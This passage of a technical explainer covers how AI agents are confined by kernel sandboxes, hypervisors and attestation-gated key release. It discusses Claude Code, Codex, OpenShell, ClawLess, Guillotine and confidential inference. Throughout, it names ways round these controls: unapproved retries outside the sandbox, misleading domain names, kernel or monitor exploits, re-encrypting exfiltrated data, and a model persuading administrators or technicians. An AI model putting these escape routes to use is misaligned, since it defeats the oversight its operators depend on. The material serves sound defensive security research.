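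The kernel forces traffic through the proxy, but the proxy decides where it may go. The proxy does not normally decrypt connections, so it relies on the site name that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach other sites by giving a misleading name, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a way to leak data.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do the servers that supply extra tools. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator or user has configured it to exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. In the mode that skips permission prompts, this retry needs no approval by default. Organisations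 can require the sandbox and disable the retry.

Codex's default permissions mode turns the sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent can then read files, edit its workspace and run routine commands, but must ask before it goes further. The Linux version has changed quickly. In November 2025, Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* found that Landlock restricted file access and seccomp blocked the network. In May 2026, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* described bubblewrap as the first layer, with seccomp and Landlock behind it and an older Landlock mode as an alternative.

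Bubblewrap can conflict with another gate, AppArmor. Recent versions of Ubuntu use AppArmor to stop ordinary programs from creating the namespaces that bubblewrap needs, because those namespaces expose more of the kernel to attack. OpenAI suggests turning this restriction off for the whole machine, while Anthropic suggests an AppArmor profile that exempts only bubblewrap.

OpenShell is an open-source sandbox for agents from NVIDIA and other companies. Red Hat ships it as a Developer Preview in OpenShift AI 3.5, its platform for running AI systems. OpenShell restricts file access with Landlock, filters system calls with seccomp and isolates the network with a namespace. A separate policy engine can allow or refuse particular web requests, for example by letting an agent read from a site but not delete anything on it. As NVIDIA explains, operators can change the network rules while a sandbox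 is running, but they have to create a new sandbox to change the file and process rules.

A new OpenShell sandbox has no outbound access. When the policy refuses a connection, OpenShell reports the missing rule to the agent, which can propose a narrow one. A developer normally approves or rejects the proposal from outside the sandbox. In an optional automatic mode, a program checks, among other things, whether the new rule would let a credential reach a new destination. If all the checks pass, OpenShell adds the rule without human review. The model doesn't make the decision, but the agent can still choose what to request and try again after each refusal. Several individually harmless rules might also combine to open a route that no one intended.

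OpenShell's file protection has two modes. According to NVIDIA, if the sandbox cannot open a path, the default mode skips it and logs a warning, while the strict mode prevents the sandbox from starting. Landlock denies whatever its rules do not allow, so skipping a path usually blocks the agent's access to it rather than exposing it. An old host kernel is a greater concern because, as NVIDIA notes, the default mode uses the newest version of Landlock that the host supports, and older versions restrict fewer operations. Only the strict mode fails if the version that the policy needs is missing.

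### Whether anyone can bypass these limits

NVIDIA makes a bolder claim for OpenShell in *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026), which says that Landlock and seccomp "cannot be bypassed through container escape techniques". Red Hat likewise claims that kernel controls cannot be bypassed, whereas an attacker can bypass controls inside the agent's software by manipulating the agent.

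These claims are right about some attacks. A malicious instruction in a document may lead the model to try to read a forbidden file, but the kernel does not process that instruction and still refuses the call. If an agent escapes its container's namespaces through a configuration mistake, its process usually still carries its Landlock and seccomp restrictions, as NVIDIA argues.

The claims do not hold for an escape that exploits a kernel flaw. A container and all its gates share the host's kernel, and an attacker who can run code in kernel mode can remove the restrictions on their own process. Red Hat describes Landlock, seccomp and network namespaces as three independent layers, but a single kernel flaw could defeat all of them. Seccomp reduces this risk by blocking system calls that an attacker might use to reach such a flaw, but it cannot block the calls the agent needs. AARM more accurately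 says that evading a kernel monitor requires a kernel exploit or a way to run outside the monitored environment.

Red Hat also credits seccomp with stopping the agent from running unexpected programs. A seccomp filter cannot do this by itself, because the call that starts a program also passes its path as a memory address. Landlock can restrict which files a process may execute.

On a Mac, OpenShell's Linux mechanisms run inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine, so a Linux kernel exploit would give the attacker control of the virtual machine but not yet of the Mac. A hypervisor runs at a lower level than the guest's kernel and can also protect parts of it.

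Many ways around a kernel sandbox don't require a kernel flaw. A command might write a file that another program later runs with full rights, or send data to an allowed site. Claude Code protects a list of its own settings files and shell startup files from such writes. Anthropic says its sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary".

### ClawLess and the malicious agent

*ClawLess* treats the agent as more dangerous than these products do. It assumes that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that malicious content will eventually turn them against their users. Its policy therefore must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

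The model divides software into three scopes. The monitor enforces the policy, the agent runs under it, and a separate sandbox holds scripts that the agent downloads or generates. Each scope has a set of permissions for every file, process, network socket and device. Writing P(e, s) for the permissions of scope s on entity e, the basic rule is

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor).

A less trusted scope may never have a permission that a more trusted one lacks. An ordinary execute permission would break this rule, because the sandbox should be able to run an unknown script and the more trusted agent should not. ClawLess uses a NoExecute permission instead. The agent has NoExecute for every file, so it cannot run scripts itself. The sandbox may lack NoExecute, so it can run them.

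Another permission, Visible, lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. The agent can then log in to a service with the credential, while the secret stays out of the text the model processes.

Permissions can change as the agent works. ClawLess gives the example of a rule that permanently bars the agent from writing to any outbound connection once it has read a sensitive file. Schneider's automaton enforces the same rule, which hinders legitimate work in the same way. Because the sandbox can have no more permissions than the agent, the rule also stops the agent from passing the file to a script that sends it.

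A solver, a program that looks for contradictions in logical formulas, checks whether a configuration obeys these policies. A compiler then translates the configuration into rules for system calls. Some calls need several permissions. For example, "sendfile" copies data directly from a file to a connection, so it needs permission to read the file and write to the connection.

Enforcement relies on gVisor, a program that handles most of the agent's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. BPF programs also examine each call as it enters the kernel. They run at a tracing point, where they can observe a call or send the process a signal but cannot refuse the call as they could at a security hook. To stop a call, therefore, either gVisor must refuse it or the monitor must kill the process. Any of these BPF programs that reads a path from the agent's memory also faces the race that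 Watson described.

To justify gVisor, *ClawLess* counts 37 published vulnerabilities for Docker in ten years, five of them with a severity score above 9 out of 10, against one for the user-space kernel approach. The comparison is weak evidence because the Docker figure comes from a list of flaws in Docker's own software rather than in the Linux kernel that containers share, and because people find more flaws in software that they study more.

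*ClawLess* describes its policies as formally verified, but the solver checks only the configuration, not whether the compiler covers every relevant system call or whether gVisor behaves correctly. The paper assumes that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, while acknowledging that no real software or hardware is free of them. That assumption fits poorly with an agent that can attack any security mechanism. The paper reports no tests of the system against attacks or on ordinary work, so it is best read as a careful design.

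### What a kernel gate cannot judge

A kernel gate that no one can bypass may still make poor decisions because it lacks the context of an action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* develops this objection by sorting actions into four classes, based on what a correct decision requires.

| Class of action | Example | What a kernel gate can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always forbidden | Connecting to a known malicious address | Refuse it reliably |
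| Normally allowed, but wrong in context | Emailing an outsider after reading customer records | Very little without signals from the application |
| Normally denied, but right in context | Deleting test records that the user asked to clear | Nothing, as it lacks the user's request |
| Too uncertain to decide yet | Changing a credential at an unusual time | Flag the action, but not settle the doubt |

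AARM says that a system with only a kernel gate cannot comply with the specification, and that vendors must not claim that it does. The checks that supply context belong in a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the agent's software, or in the service that runs a hosted agent.

The objection is strongest for the third class, because a record of system calls doesn't contain the user's request for the deletion. But AARM probably underrates what the kernel can do for the second class. A kernel gate can record that a process read a certain file and then block its connections. ClawLess proposes this, and ActPlane and ContractWarden do it in working systems. Someone still has to decide beforehand which files and connections matter, and the gate can't distinguish an email to a colleague from an email to a stranger if both go through the same encrypted connection to a mail server.

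Checks that use more context also have weaknesses. AARM acknowledges that code inside the agent's software is easier to bypass, because a malicious program can call a tool without going through it. One signal it recommends is "semantic distance", an estimate of how far an action has drifted from the user's original request. This estimate depends on how software interprets language, so a carefully worded action might fool it, whereas a kernel rule about a path or an address doesn't depend on wording.

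AARM recommends the kernel gate as a backstop, and it can still block access to a forbidden file or address if an attacker gets past the contextual check. It protects much less when the harmful action uses access that the task requires, such as the connection the agent in the running example uses to publish its release.

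## How hypervisor gates control a machine from beneath

A hypervisor gate can keep working after a kernel flaw defeats a kernel gate, because an agent that takes over its whole virtual machine still depends on the hypervisor for disk blocks and network packets. Engineers mostly use this control to confine a virtual machine and treat everything in it as untrusted. They can also use it to protect the guest's kernel from tampering, so that the kernel's own gates keep working longer.

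Hosted agents usually run in virtual machines already. According to *Tide* (2026), a paper on these agents' memory use, platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B give each agent its own microVM, a virtual machine with very few emulated devices. The harness and the agent's commands both run inside the microVM, and the harness calls the model over the network. An attacker who takes over the microVM therefore also takes over any checks in the harness.

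### How the hypervisor takes back control

As in Popek and Goldberg's design, the hypervisor takes control only when the guest traps. Engineers call this a VM exit, and the gVisor project describes it as the only way out of a virtual machine. Current processors let the hypervisor choose in advance many of the instructions that cause an exit. At an exit, the processor saves the guest's registers, records the reason and switches to the hypervisor. A hardware timer also forces exits, so a guest that loops forever cannot keep control of the processor.

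Ordinary memory access doesn't require an exit to the hypervisor. The guest kernel keeps page tables that translate the addresses programs use into what the guest treats as physical addresses. The processor then translates those addresses through a second set of page tables, which only the hypervisor can change. If the second set has no entry for an address, or forbids that kind of access, the processor exits to the hypervisor. A hostile guest kernel therefore can't reach another guest's memory by rewriting its own tables.

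Devices could bypass both sets of tables, because a network card or graphics processor (GPU) can write to memory without going through the main processor. Hypervisors usually avoid the problem by keeping the real device and giving the guest an emulated one, software that imitates a disk or network card. If they hand over a real device, they rely on an IOMMU, a hardware unit that translates the addresses the device uses and blocks any outside the guest's memory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports giving virtual machines direct access to GPUs this way. It notes that this access weakens the isolation boundary and that cloud providers avoid it for untrusted work.

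On a Linux host, KVM and a virtual machine monitor share the hypervisor's job. KVM, part of the host's kernel, handles exits and the second page tables. The monitor, an ordinary program, sets up the virtual machine and emulates most of its devices.

### A network send, step by step

Suppose the agent in the running example publishes its release from a microVM run by Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor that Amazon Web Services wrote for its Lambda and Fargate services. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the monitor's design. The microVM's emulated network card follows virtio, a standard in which the guest's driver and the device exchange data through shared memory.

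1. The agent's program encrypts the package and writes the bytes to a socket. This is an ordinary system call to the guest kernel.
2. The guest kernel splits the bytes into packets and wraps each one in an Ethernet frame. The driver puts the frame in a buffer and adds a descriptor, which gives the buffer's address and length, to a shared queue.
3. The driver writes to a register of the emulated card. No real register exists there, so the write causes a VM exit, and KVM notifies Firecracker.
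4. Firecracker finds the frame through the descriptor, applies any rate limit and writes the frame to a TAP device, an imitation network port in the host's kernel.
5. The host kernel treats the frame as if it had arrived over a cable. Its firewall rules can drop the packet. Otherwise the kernel typically replaces the guest's private address with the host's and sends the packet out through the real card.
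6. Firecracker marks the buffer as used and signals the guest, whose driver can then reuse it.

The host can refuse the traffic at steps 4 and 5 even if the agent controls the guest kernel. But a hostile guest can write false addresses and lengths into its descriptors, so Firecracker has to check that each buffer lies within the guest's own memory. A mistake in such a check can let a guest escape.

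At this point the host has network addresses, port numbers, sizes and encrypted bytes. In a sandbox from Earendil Works, the host software also parses the frames, relays name lookups in a restricted form, decrypts web traffic and drops most other traffic. It can insert a password into a request without the guest holding it. Because the host can read the decrypted traffic, a policy can refer to web requests, but a hostile guest can encrypt the customer's data a second time and put the result in a request that the policy allows.

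### How much of the host a guest can reach

The main argument for running an agent in a virtual machine rather than a container is that its system calls go to a separate kernel instead of the host's. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, argues that a malicious agent would have to escape the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. The strength of that argument depends on how much code the monitor contains and what privileges it has on the host.

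QEMU, the usual monitor for ordinary virtual machines, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020 and could emulate over 40 devices. According to the Linux news site LWN, much of that code has nothing to do with running virtual machines under KVM, so the total overstates how much code one guest can attack. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, written in the memory-safe language Rust, and emulated only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) gives a later count of roughly 60,000 lines.

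Firecracker is also designed for the possibility that a guest takes over the monitor itself. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process with the kernel gates from the previous section. The process gets its own namespaces, few privileges and a directory that holds only what this microVM needs. In 2020 its seccomp filter allowed 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 device-control commands. An agent that exploited a flaw in Firecracker would still be confined to this sandbox and would need another flaw to escape it.

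gVisor, on which ClawLess relies, does not need a virtual machine. Its substitute kernel is a program called the Sentry, written in the memory-safe language Go. If the agent asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host kernel receives no request. The Sentry does need the host for some work, such as waiting and reading stored files, and a separate process manages the container's files. Breaking out usually requires a flaw in the Sentry and another in the host kernel, which share no code.

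An operator can weaken this separation by configuring gVisor to use the host's network code instead of its own. gVisor (2020) counted about 1.1 million lines of network code in Linux, several times the size of all of gVisor.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server with default settings. They recorded which host system calls each product's runtime made while running a trivial command and a small data-analysis script. They also read the runtimes' seccomp filters and tried 28 ways of learning about the host from inside the sandboxes.

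| Product and engine | Kernel the agent calls | Different host calls observed (light / heavy task) | Host calls the filter allows | Leaks found, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Its own Linux | 5 / 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | Its own Linux | 13 / 13 | 55 | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | Its own Linux | 22 / 25 | No filter | 0 |
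| gVisor | The Sentry | 33 / 41 | 84 | 2 |
| Daytona (runc container) | The host's Linux | 57 / 62 | No filter | 10 |

These figures support the usual ranking of microVMs above containers. But Daytona is a poor example of a container, because its software starts containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's standard system-call filter. The microVM products also differ. Firecracker's filter allows 55 calls, up from 24 in 2020, while microsandbox leaves all such hardening to the operator.

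The counts also exclude KVM's work. KVM runs inside the host's kernel, had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020, and can handle many exits without the monitor making another system call. An attacker who exploits a flaw there gains kernel rights immediately, bypassing the jailer. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that device emulation in the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, and that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a system more secure.

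Nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs virtual machines of its own, exposes still more of KVM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that an ordinary program in an Arrakis guest could open KVM's control device and get real responses from it. The online course *Firecracker Networking by Hand* needs nested virtualisation and is suspended because its host, iximiuz Labs, disabled the feature after serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel.

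gVisor did better than Firecracker on another of their measures. They checked whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits had used, and found that it could reach 5 in gVisor and 7 in E2B, which uses Firecracker. But the checks ran inside the sandbox, so for a microVM they mostly describe the guest's own kernel. An agent that exploits one of those features in E2B gains control of its guest but still has to get past Firecracker or KVM to reach the host.

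### Files and purposes

A small interface to the host also gives a gate less information. Firecracker's designers chose to give guests a virtual disk of numbered blocks instead of access to the host's file system, because file systems are large and complex and the simpler interface keeps much of the host kernel out of the guest's reach. As a result, the host has no file name to check, which is an example of the semantic gap. gVisor does have the name, because it handles the agent's "open" call itself.

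A hypervisor can try to recover the missing context by reading the guest's memory and interpreting the kernel's records of processes and open files. This works if the kernel is uncompromised, but those records may be false once an attacker controls it.

In the running example, it would be more reliable for the company to put the customer's file on its own virtual disk, attach the disk only when the agent needs it, and cut the guest's outside network at the same moment. This enforces the rule "no outbound connection after reading file F" for the whole virtual machine. The host does not have to track child processes or copies of the file, and a compromised guest kernel cannot undo the decision. Schneider's automaton had the same drawback, but it is greater here because no program in that virtual machine can then publish the release.

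*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check requests by file name while keeping the policy out of the agent's reach. The agent runs in one virtual machine and the checks run in another. Hardware protection isolates the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card. It has a file-system device and a socket device, and the second machine serves both. A request to open "data/customer.csv" therefore arrives as a path, and the second machine can refuse it even if the agent controls its own kernel. The second machine also holds the credentials and writes the log. The prototype takes its policy software from OpenShell.

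The design moves the risk that Firecracker's engineers avoided into the second virtual machine. That machine's kernel, policy software and file-system code must all handle hostile requests correctly, and so must the firmware that connects the two machines. Abdollahi and colleagues found that file-system performance and latency for short network messages each worsened by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. They tested on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware.

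Airlock explicitly does not establish the intent behind an action its policy permits, and it does not cover misuse of remote services the agent may use.

### Protecting the guest's own kernel

A hypervisor can also use the second page tables to stop a guest kernel from changing parts of itself. Windows does this with virtualization-based security. Microsoft's hypervisor runs beneath Windows and divides the system into two levels. The ordinary kernel, its drivers and all normal applications run in the lower level. A much smaller secure kernel runs in the upper level, in memory that the lower level cannot read or change.

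A feature called memory integrity prevents the ordinary kernel from making a page of kernel code executable on its own. The secure kernel first checks the code's signature, and the hypervisor then makes the page executable but not writable. Another feature, Credential Guard, keeps certain login secrets in the upper level.

Suppose an agent exploits a flaw and takes control of the ordinary Windows kernel. These protections still refuse three things:

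- running new, unsigned code in kernel mode
- overwriting existing kernel code, including the code of a security check
- reading the secrets that Credential Guard holds

The agent can still change most of the kernel's data. It might alter the record of which user a process belongs to, or switch off a security product by changing a setting in memory. It can also call existing kernel functions in any order and read any file that Windows can read. A kernel gate's rules are usually data, so protecting only the gate's code leaves its rules vulnerable to such changes.

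Linux is harder to lock in this way because it writes and patches some of its own code while running. For example, it normally compiles a BPF program into new machine code when loading it. A hypervisor that blocked all new kernel code would also block BPF-based gates, so it needs a trusted way to approve them. In 2023 Microsoft engineers published draft patches for comment, called Hypervisor-Enforced Kernel Integrity, which let a Linux guest have its hypervisor lock memory permissions and some processor settings.

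On Android phones, Samsung's Real-time Kernel Protection also protects kernel data. The kernel must request changes to its page tables, or to the records of each process's rights, through a more privileged layer. That layer can refuse a change that would directly give an ordinary process administrator rights. Google's protected KVM instead keeps the Android kernel from reading the memory of selected virtual machines, so work in them stays private even if the kernel is compromised.

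### Guillotine: a hypervisor for the model itself

All of these designs confine the program that carries out a model's commands, but the model itself usually runs on other machines. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for those machines, on the assumption that a very capable model may try to study its sandbox and escape. Ordinary hypervisors share processor cores and caches with their guests, so a guest can sometimes infer the hypervisor's activity from small differences in timing. Guillotine would physically separate the hypervisor from its guests.

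In Guillotine, some processor cores run only the model and others run only the hypervisor, and each group has its own memory. The model cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so Guillotine doesn't need a second set of page tables to protect it. The model cores also have no sensitive instructions for the hypervisor to trap. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its state, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or cut its power. It can read the model's memory while the model's cores are halted.

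A model core cannot contact any device directly, including a GPU. The hypervisor grants it ports, each leading to one device. To use a port, the model writes a request into a shared region of memory, and the write interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request, contacts the device if the request is acceptable, and puts the result in the shared region. The hardware limits the rate of interrupts so that the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor.

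**Locked executable memory.** Once the model is running, its cores cannot create executable pages or change existing ones. Mickens and colleagues intend this to stop a model from improving itself by adding code. It blocks new machine code, but a program already in memory could still interpret new instructions stored as data. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are also data, and the paper only briefly mentions locking the pages that hold them. Large models do most of their computing on GPUs, which a lock on the model cores' memory would not by itself cover.

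**Attestation.** Before loading a model, an administrators' console checks signed evidence that the chips are genuine and run a valid version of the hypervisor. The chips also have tamper-evident protection. People inspect the site periodically, partly to make sure the model has not persuaded a technician to add hardware.

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Relaxing it takes at least five votes and tightening it takes three. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators either to loosen its restrictions or to stop the others from tightening them. The hypervisor can tighten isolation by itself but cannot relax it. If the hypervisor and the console lose contact, the system goes offline.

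| Isolation level | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks | Not needed |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | Five votes |
| 3. Severed | All ports close, but the cores stay on for examination | Five votes |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power and the cables disconnect | Five votes, then reconnection |
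| 5. Decapitation | As offline, but the system damages the cables | Five votes, then new cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | Impossible |

As the rules stand, the three votes that put a model on probation would also be enough to destroy the data centre.

Guillotine is a design from a workshop paper and needs chips that nobody has built for it. Mickens and colleagues report no prototype, simulation, attack test or performance measurement. Several of its parts have precedents, such as Apple's locks on executable memory and the formal proofs for seL4, but nobody has tested the combination.

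The cost is unknown too. The operator would have to buy extra cores and memory for the hypervisor, maintain the physical switches and pay for inspections. The hypervisor would also have to examine each request to a GPU, since the design doesn't let guests use hardware directly. This could slow a large model considerably. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They propose that governments require it for models that pose systemic risks and reduce the legal liability of companies that use it.

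Guillotine also relies on a detector to identify when the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box. They mention candidates, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs or tools that examine and alter its internal calculations, but do not choose one or give an error rate. A false alarm could shut down a service that many people depend on. If the detector misses misbehavior, the model stays at the standard level with its ports open.

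The detector is part of the hypervisor software, which Mickens and colleagues want engineers to verify formally. Engineers can prove that a small program never writes outside its own memory, but they have no comparable way to prove that a detector recognises every harmful plan, because nobody has formally defined a harmful plan. The detector must also process data that the model has written, so a flaw in the detector could let a hostile model into the hypervisor despite the separate cores and memory.

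## How key-release gates withhold a secret until a machine is checked

Kernel and hypervisor gates work only while some layer of the agent's own machine remains uncompromised. If an action needs a key from another machine, whoever holds the key can block the action by withholding it. In the running example, the agent can't read the customer's encrypted file without the decryption key or publish a release without the publishing credential, even if it controls its whole virtual machine.

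Companies usually keep such keys in a key management service, which stores keys and answers requests to use them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running AI models inside protected machines, decryption then requires permission under the service's policy, whereas without the service anyone who knows the key can decrypt the data.

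To distinguish a sound machine from a compromised one, the service needs evidence about the machine's software that must come from hardware the software cannot alter. A password doesn't help, because an attacker who controls the machine can read the password and send it.

### Measured boot and sealing

A computer starts in stages. Built-in code loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. The stage sends this hash to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which keeps a running record in registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, and the chip then computes

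new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next stage),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The registers return to a fixed starting value only when the machine restarts.

Suppose an attacker replaces the bootloader with a malicious one. The firmware measures it before running it, so the register already holds a different value when the attacker's code starts. To restore the expected value, the attacker would have to find an input that makes H produce it, which is infeasible for a sound hash function. Nothing measures the first piece of code that runs, so everyone who relies on the record has to trust that code.

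Measured boot only keeps a record, whereas secure boot can stop the machine from starting. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the firmware checks the bootloader's signature and halts if it is invalid. But an old bootloader with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. Its measurement identifies the exact version, so a checker can reject it.

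A TPM can also act as a gate by sealing a secret. The owner has the chip encrypt the secret along with a set of register values, and the chip decrypts it only if its registers match those values. Many laptops protect their disk keys this way. A thief who removes the disk, or starts the laptop with other software, gets only encrypted data.

Sealing is a weak control on an agent that takes over a running machine. The registers still hold the values from a clean start, so the chip would unseal the secret again. In some designs, the machine therefore extends a register with an arbitrary value as soon as it has read the secret, which prevents the chip from unsealing it again until the next restart. Sealing also gives nobody outside the machine a way to block the secret's release. A routine kernel update can lock out the owner unless they seal the secret again for the new version.

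### Sending the record to someone else

In remote attestation, security hardware signs the recorded measurements of a machine's software with a private key that no software can read, and a verifier on another machine checks the signature and the measurements. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor that encrypts the memory also measures the software that the virtual machine loads. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

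The verifier also has to know that the signature came from real hardware. Each chip contains a unique secret from the factory, which certifies the key that signs the chip's reports (Gloria Z, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026). A chain of certificates connects that key to the manufacturer. Without these certificates, the verifier would know only that some key had signed some hash. Anyone who relies on attestation therefore trusts the manufacturer to build the chip correctly and protect its own keys.

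### Loading encrypted weights

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, for companies that want to run their models on a customer's machines without revealing the weights. Suppose a model provider installs its model in a bank's data centre using this design. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with details of the key exchange from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

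1. The provider builds and signs an image of the virtual machine, encrypts the weights and gives the key service a release policy. If it shipped the weights unencrypted, anyone who could read the disk would have them, and the later checks would be pointless.
2. The bank's operator starts the confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures the image. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could read the key from memory as soon as it arrived.
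3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. Without a nonce, an attacker could record a sound machine's answer and replay it from a compromised one.
4. The guest creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs its measurements together with the nonce and the public key. If the signature did not cover the public key, the host could forward the genuine evidence with a public key of its own, and the service would encrypt the weights' key for the host.
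5. The GPU signs its own measurements and the nonce. If the verifier did not ask for this, the operator could attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights there.
6. The verifier checks the signatures, follows the certificates back to the manufacturers, looks for revoked certificates and compares the measurements with approved values. If it ignored the certificates, an attacker could invent the evidence. If it skipped the comparison, a genuine chip running a program that steals weights would pass.
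7. The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier found. It then encrypts the weights' key with the guest's public key. The guest's network traffic passes through the host, so the operator could read a key that the service sent unencrypted.
8. The guest decrypts the key and the weights in protected memory and starts to accept requests. If it wrote the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, the operator could copy them.

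The evidence in steps 4 and 5 must also come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could combine a sound processor's report with a report from a sound GPU in another machine. Kostal's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, a draft standard from May 2026, has the key service release secrets only if the verifier has established that all the parts are trusted and bound together.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes tests that operators can run on their own installation with a sample key that protects nothing. They change the firmware, the disk image or the number of virtual processors, or let a certificate expire, and confirm that the key doesn't arrive. The gate should also fail closed when the key service is down. NVIDIA gives no results for these tests.

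### How a GPU joins the protected machine

The weights also have to be readable on the GPU. NVIDIA publishes few details about how its H100 protects them, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip.

At start-up, the GPU combines a secret from the factory with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its report. The report has 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference files from NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver might supply a false one.

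The processor and the H100 exchange data through a buffer in ordinary memory. The host can read this buffer, so each side encrypts data before putting it there. The GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in the register space. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, 1,042 positions (0.02%) did, and they could not establish what most of these do. They also found that the driver encrypts its commands to one of the GPU's processors but not the queue information around them, which a hostile host might change to repeat or omit a command.

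The GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine that controls it, because an attacker who takes over that machine can use the GPU as its owner would. Intel advises customers to attest the processor and GPU together, since the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU.

Confidential mode slows models down, and support for using several GPUs together has been uneven. In August 2025, NVIDIA noted that its multi-GPU mode for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, left the links between GPUs unencrypted.

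### Who controls the key service

The exchange protects the weights only as well as the key service protects its release policy, because anyone with permission to edit that policy can in effect decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a company that keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in one Amazon cloud account. An attacker who gains administrator access to the account can find the weights, identify the key and edit the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. They do not have to defeat attestation, because the new policy no longer requires it.

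The model owner could instead run the key service on its own machine, outside the cloud account, so that the cloud administrator could no longer change the policy. But the owner would then have to secure a connection over an outside network, store keys safely and check attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the key storage and attestation checks may be hard to engineer.

A third arrangement puts the key service inside the protected machine, where it generates the key, and the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the two highest security levels in a report by RAND, a research organisation, effectively require this. Those levels are for defending dangerous models against the most capable attackers, including states. The arrangement is hard to build on some current systems because they give the protected machine no permanent storage for its keys.

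The guest's administrators are another risk. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across a group of machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read secrets there. Their system releases keys to an individual application after measuring it, and disables the guest kernel's features for copying out memory. NVIDIA's container design instead uses a fixed policy inside the guest that NVIDIA says blocks such commands from the host.

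The approved measurements also have to correspond to code that someone has examined. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, outsiders can review the source, compile it, and check that the file's hash matches the approved value. Otherwise they have to trust whoever built the image.

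### What companies have deployed

Several products already use attestation to decide whether a machine may receive secrets, but they mostly protect users' data. In Model Vault Encrypted, a service from the AI company Cohere, software on the customer's side checks the remote machine before sending it a prompt. The software encrypts the prompt with a public key that the signed evidence covers, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*. Gloria Z lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as having similar designs in production.

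The evidence for protecting weights is less clear. NVIDIA's virtual-machine architecture is a design for others to build, though NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one validated version that uses key-management software from Fortanix. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say the container version is generally available, so customers can use it, but this doesn't show that a leading AI company does.

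Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which most of the server that runs the model is untrusted. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator, the chip that does the model's calculations. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. In June 2025, Anthropic said its work on such a system was at an early stage, and the hardware for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators was not yet well established. In the meantime, the company planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings. That interim version would not protect the weights from an attacker who controls the hypervisor.

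Anthropic also suggested that the loader might one day refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier, which checks for harmful content, had signed the request. The loader would then be a gate on the model's use as well as protecting its weights. This was only an idea in 2025, and its effectiveness would depend on how well the classifier recognises harm.

### Releasing a key or using it for the agent

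A key service can send the key to the requesting machine, or keep the key and use it on the machine's behalf. Only a service that keeps the key can examine every use of it.

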